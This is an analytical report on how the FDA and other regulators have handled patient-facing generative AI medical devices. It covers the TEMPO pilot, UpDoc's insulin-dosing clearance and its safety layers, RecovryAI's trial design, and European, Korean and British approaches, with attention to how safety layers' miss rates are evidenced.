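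FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* announced the first participant, the glucose-monitoring company Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. The announcement states that FDA has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for the uses in the pilot. By August, Cadence, Limbic and SonderMind had brought the total to four, according to MedTech Dive. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* reports that Cadence and Limbic use generative AI, and Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* reports that Dexcom does too.

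Limbic's service is the closest to an open conversation with a patient. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes a voice agent that delivers 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, with a clinician overseeing the service. Limbic has published seven peer-reviewed papers, including a randomised evaluation of its therapy agents. Innolitics points out that the public record does not show exactly what evidence FDA reviewed, and that the other three companies have published little about their study designs.

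The pilot may produce less evidence about safety layers than about benefits. For example, SonderMind's app is not meant for people experiencing suicidality. That exclusion protects patients but leaves fewer crises in which to test a safeguard, even though some users will develop suicidal thoughts after they start. A six-monthly report with no serious incidents would have the same weakness as Slingshot's six cases unless it also included the number of emergencies.

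FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) questions whether FDA has the statutory authority to let some devices in the pilot onto the market without authorisation while requiring it for similar devices outside the pilot. FDA's usual answer would be that it is only choosing not to enforce the law. That position is easier to defend for about 40 companies, the most FDA currently expects to select, than for every maker of a generative device.

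### Who should be accountable after sale

Device law makes the manufacturer responsible for surveillance, but FDA is asking who else should take part. Digital Health Insights lists questions about the roles of hospitals, clinicians and independent evaluators, and about vendors that do not own the models their products use.

ATA Action, like the provider groups mentioned earlier, wants manufacturers to be responsible for these devices. Hospitals have practical reasons for this position. Many lack the resources to evaluate or monitor AI tools, according to MedTech Dive's account of the 2025 comments. A small hospital would also see too few missed clots to recognise a pattern, while the manufacturer can combine data from all its customers.

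But the manufacturer can't do this work alone. The hospital's records show whether the patient later had a scan, and its rota determines whether a nurse answers at night. A sensible contract would make the company responsible for analysing the data and suspending the assistant, and the hospital responsible for supplying outcomes and staffing the handoff. The base model's vendor would have to give notice of changes. Without such terms, the company might never learn about the clot, and the hospital might not find out that other hospitals had seen the same error.

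Holding the manufacturer accountable also means that it investigates its own product. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive expects FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates about their devices. A company that finds more missed emergencies has more incidents to report and may have to suspend sales, so it has a reason to search less thoroughly. Independent clinicians, an option in FDA's paper, would help only if they chose the sample themselves and reported how many real emergencies it contained as well as how many failures.

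## What regulators have accepted so far

The best-documented case of a regulator accepting a conversational clinical product is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the submission. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026) reports a median of 142 days for AI devices cleared that year. UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance six months after FDA granted it and described the product as the first cleared software device with patient-facing large language models.

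### A conversation around a dose calculator

A clinician prescribes UpDoc and sets up each patient's plan in a web portal. The plan covers the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do about abnormal readings and symptoms. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, chatting or speaking.

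FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* names two cloud components behind the app, a "conversation service" and a "clinical service". Patients talk to the conversation service. The software computes their insulin instructions from the clinician's settings, and Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) says the clinical service does this calculation.

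In UpDoc, fixed rules set the dose and the language model handles the conversation around them. In the discharge assistant, by contrast, a language model writes the advice and the safety layers try to catch its mistakes. UpDoc's arrangement is closer to safe design than to a protective measure, because the language model doesn't set the dose.

UpDoc still has several safety layers. The company's own summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes them:

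- By default, an adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20%, though the clinician can set another limit.
- Repeated dose decreases trigger a review by the clinician.
- If a patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the app follows the plan, which may mean changing the dose or locking.
- If a patient reports any other symptom, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

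The symptom lock is the nearest equivalent to the discharge assistant's emergency-symptom checker, but its task is much easier because it treats all symptoms the same way and doesn't have to judge how urgent an unfamiliar one is. The drawback is over-referral. Taken literally, the rule would lock out a patient who mentions a sore knee. Neither summary gives a figure for how often this happens.

The lock and the dose limit both depend on the conversation service correctly recording what the patient said. Innolitics considers errors in this step the main remaining risk from the language model. Suppose a patient says that her glucose is "one fifteen" and the software records 150. If her target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL, the true reading calls for no change in dose, but the recorded one could lead to more insulin. Averaging several readings reduces the effect of a single error. If she gives three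 readings of 115 and the software records one as 150, the average is about 127, still in range. If it records two as 150, the average is about 138, which is above the range.

The 20% limit would then cap a mistaken increase from 20 units at 24 units. But the plan can permit an increase every three days, and three such increases in a row would take her to nearly 35 units if the clinician's maximum allowed it. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Reporting that she felt shaky might trigger the lock, but only if the conversation service recorded it.

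### The evidence FDA recorded

FDA's summary lists several kinds of evidence and publishes almost no results.

| Evidence | What FDA's summary records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software documentation | Requirements, design, traceability and test evidence, at the "major" level of concern | Number of tests and error rates |
| Risk analysis | Software hazards, their clinical implications and the measures against them | The individual hazards |
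| Cybersecurity | Measures suited to the device's connections and data | Any test with manipulative messages |
| Usability studies | Patients and clinicians could perform all critical tasks safely | Number of participants and errors |
| Clinical studies | "Not applicable" | |

"Major" was the highest of three levels in FDA's 2005 software guidance. FDA has since replaced those levels with Basic and Enhanced. FDA's reviewers saw the full submission, so an item missing from the public summary may well have been in the file. But another manufacturer can't tell whether FDA asked how often the conversation service misrecords a glucose reading, or what rate it would have accepted.

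UpDoc needed no clinical study because it had a close predicate. The d-Nav System, which FDA cleared in 2019, also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients using d-Nav enter data on a keypad. The company's summary presents UpDoc's voice and chat as further ways to enter the same kind of data, alongside the new symptom reporting and lock. The clearance therefore rests mostly on the case already accepted for a dose calculator, and software and usability tests cover the differences.

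UpDoc's founders led a randomised trial at Stanford of the product's predecessor, a voice assistant that adjusted long-acting insulin. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that patients reached their best dose sooner than with standard care, took their insulin more reliably and had better glucose control. The trial ended in December 2022, and Innolitics dates the company's first public claims about language models to January 2024. The trial supports giving insulin instructions by voice, but it is weak evidence of how accurately a later language model records what patients say.

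US regulators normally clear AI devices without a clinical trial. Researchers could link only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices to a registered prospective trial (Shroff, 2026, *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*).

UpDoc's legal category also gives later manufacturers little help. FDA classified UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation originally named for devices that predict lung function. Innolitics notes that this regulation has no detailed list of special controls, so it sets no requirements for a conversational layer.

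### What UpDoc can change without a new submission

FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc. FDA's summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five, and the company's summary also has five.

| Category | Examples from FDA's summary | Possible effect on a safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | Number of readings averaged, maximum configurable dose, definitions of symptoms | Moves the limits that the layers enforce |
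| Insulin products | New insulins, dose ranges from updated guidelines | Updates the fixed rules |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, sliding scales | Adds rules |
| User interface | Spanish and Mandarin, new layouts | May change how well patients and software understand each other |
| Data input | New glucose monitors, Apple HealthKit, voice commands | Adds routes by which wrong values can enter |

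Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose, and must not alter the core clinical decisions. The new version must pass all its automated tests. Values imported from another source must match manually entered ones exactly, with no unit conversion errors.

The first category is the most useful precedent for safety layers. A change to a control for a serious hazard would usually need a new 510(k), yet under this plan UpDoc can revise the definition of "hypoglycemia symptoms" (signs of low blood sugar), which can affect when the app locks. FDA has therefore accepted some changes to a safety layer in advance. The discharge assistant's manufacturer could reasonably propose a similar plan for its list of tick-box symptoms. The precedent would be harder to apply to a checker that judges free text, because nobody can tell the effect of a new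 threshold just by reading it, as a clinician can with a revised list.

A 100% pass rate also suits fixed rules better than conversation. Even if the conversation service recorded all 299 test readings correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, a patient who reports one reading a day would have three or four wrong entries a year.

None of the five categories mentions the conversation service's model or its prompt, so the clearance is not a public example of FDA agreeing in advance to a new base model. If a vendor retired the model, UpDoc would apparently have to apply the ordinary rule and decide whether a replacement could significantly affect safety. A new model that confused 115 and 150 more often would change the doses patients receive, even though UpDoc could argue that the dose calculation had stayed the same.

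### Has FDA authorised a generative AI device?

Neither FDA's summary nor UpDoc's mentions a language model. Innolitics found no model name, version or prompt in the public record, although 2024 press reports had named GPT-4 and Google models as parts of UpDoc's technology.

Official statements also seem to contradict the company's announcement. On 10 June 2026, two weeks before the announcement, the Congressional Research Service wrote that FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. That could have been because nobody had yet publicised UpDoc's clearance. But after FDA's August discussion paper, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had not authorised any such device. The spokesperson did not explain how this could be consistent with UpDoc's clearance.

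The most likely explanation is that people are counting different things. FDA's guidance defines an AI-enabled device as one with at least one AI-enabled device function. If FDA regards the dose calculation as UpDoc's device function and the conversation as a way of entering data, the product could contain a language model without FDA considering it a generative AI device. This would also fit the choice of a dose calculator as the predicate. FDA has not confirmed this explanation.

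Innolitics initially raised the possibility that the June announcement referred to a newer clearance not yet in FDA's database. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a July alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, connects the announcement to the December clearance, as does IntuitionLabs.

Hospitals can't currently rely on FDA's records to find out whether a cleared device contains a language model. IntuitionLabs reports that FDA plans to explore ways to tag devices that use foundation models and has invited manufacturers to identify them.

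A hospital also has to compare the clearance with the sales material. UpDoc's announcement describes a platform whose agents adjust medications, help with laboratory orders and coordinate with care teams. The cleared indication covers insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes. Some of the other functions may not be device functions, but FDA's clearance of the insulin function does not show that they are safe. According to IntuitionLabs, Cleveland Clinic's chief digital officer called the clearance "an important factor" in its decision to pilot the platform.

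### RecovryAI's trial of advice after joint replacement

RecovryAI's assistant, which FDA has not authorised, is a much closer match for the discharge assistant. A surgeon prescribes it, and it talks to patients recovering at home from hip or knee replacement. It compares what they report with the expected course of recovery, gives guidance if all seems well, and alerts the care team if something looks wrong.

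In March 2026, FDA granted the product a breakthrough designation, which gives a company earlier and more frequent contact with the agency but is not approval. RecovryAI states that it must still meet the full requirements for showing safety and reliability. Other generative products with the designation include tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that draft reports on chest X-rays, according to MedTech Dive.

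RecovryAI plans to apply through the De Novo route and has discussed its evidence with FDA since 2024. Those discussions helped shape the main outcome measure, the sample size method and the physicians' review. The trial's design is therefore a better guide to what FDA might want than anything in UpDoc's record.

The trial finished collecting patient data in July 2026. It ran for 15 months at three US centres, where 525 patients had more than 43,200 conversations with the assistant. Three blinded orthopaedic surgeons independently judge each eligible conversation. The main outcome is concordance, meaning how often the assistant's classifications and recommendations agree with the surgeons'. The company has not yet published a result.

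Few evaluations of patient-facing language models are nearly this large, and this one uses messages from real patients. But high overall agreement can hide rare failures, as it can when a language model grades replies. If 1% of the conversations (432) described a complication and the assistant missed half of them, concordance could still be 99.5%.

The number of patients also limits what the trial can show about rare emergencies. If 1% of the 525 developed a clot, the trial would include about five such patients. Even if the assistant recognised all five, its true miss rate for patients with clots could be as high as 45%. The 82 or so conversations per patient don't solve this, because they are not independent tests.

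The protocol partly addresses the problem with about 1,500 generated conversations about uncommon and complex cases. RecovryAI based each one on a real conversation that physicians had already judged, then had the generated version independently checked for clinical plausibility. That should make them more realistic than emergencies written from scratch, but the company's own software generated them. The study of Medicaid patients' messages showed that a test set can contain the right medical problems and still be easier than what patients write. It would be useful to compare the assistant's miss rate on the generated conversations with its rate on the real ones they came from.

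Physicians oversaw the assistant throughout the trial, whereas the intended product would assess and triage patients without a clinician in every interaction. A low rate of harm in the trial could therefore be partly due to physicians stepping in. The blinded review avoids part of this problem, since surgeons can judge the assistant's recommendation regardless of what happened next. But the review can't show how quickly an ordinary care team would respond to an alert.

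The announced measures also concern the assistant as a whole, so they leave open how much any one safety layer contributed.

### Decisions and trials in Europe, South Korea and Britain

Prof. Valmed, a language model device from the German company Validated Medical Information, carries a CE mark in the EU as a class IIb device. It answers clinicians' open clinical questions with the help of documents retrieved from a vetted medical collection. This is a broader task than UpDoc's, but the users are professionals who can check the sources, so the certificate doesn't show what a notified body would demand before a similar model answered patients directly.

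Other manufacturers can learn less from a European certificate than from a US clearance. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and class III devices. The manufacturer of a class IIb device does not have to publish its miss rates or the notified body's questions about them.

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published a guideline on the approval and review of generative AI medical devices in January 2025, well before FDA's discussion paper. Manufacturers can learn from a guideline what reviewers intend to examine, but only decisions on real products can show how much evidence reviewers accept as enough.

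Britain's AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which the MHRA and manufacturers work through regulatory problems using real products. The first group included Philips software that drafts the summary of a radiology report, and a tool from Automedica that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. Taking part does not authorise a product. Some delegates at the later workshop favoured restricting responses to predefined uses, which is close to UpDoc's design, but a manufacturer can't infer from their preference what miss rate the MHRA would accept.

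### How far UpDoc's precedent reaches

*The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, attributes the clearance to "keeping the model away from the decisions". It expects later applicants to give the model a little more of the decision each time. UpDoc is moving that way. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, will fund UpDoc to build an autonomous agent for heart failure, and that UpDoc will seek FDA authorisation for it.

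The discharge assistant's manufacturer could copy UpDoc's design. A surgeon would set a recovery plan, the model would ask about swelling, pain and breathlessness, and fixed rules would determine whether the response was an approved leaflet, a nurse or an ambulance. Any symptom outside the plan would go to a person. UpDoc's record suggests that FDA might accept software tests and usability studies as evidence for much of this product. The manufacturer would still have to measure how often the model failed to pass on a symptom, because the rules can act only on symptoms the model reports.

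A device that gives advice after surgery could not use UpDoc as its predicate, because a 510(k) device needs the same intended use as its predicate and UpDoc is for insulin dosing. The likelier route is De Novo, or a 510(k) with RecovryAI's product as the predicate if FDA authorises that product first.

UpDoc's record would help the manufacturer even less if it kept the original design, in which the model writes its own replies. The hardest question would then be how many falsely reassuring replies the checker lets through, which doesn't arise for UpDoc because its model composes no advice. Prof. Valmed's model does compose answers, but a clinician reads them. No regulator has yet published a decision accepting a particular miss rate for a layer that supervises open-ended advice to patients.
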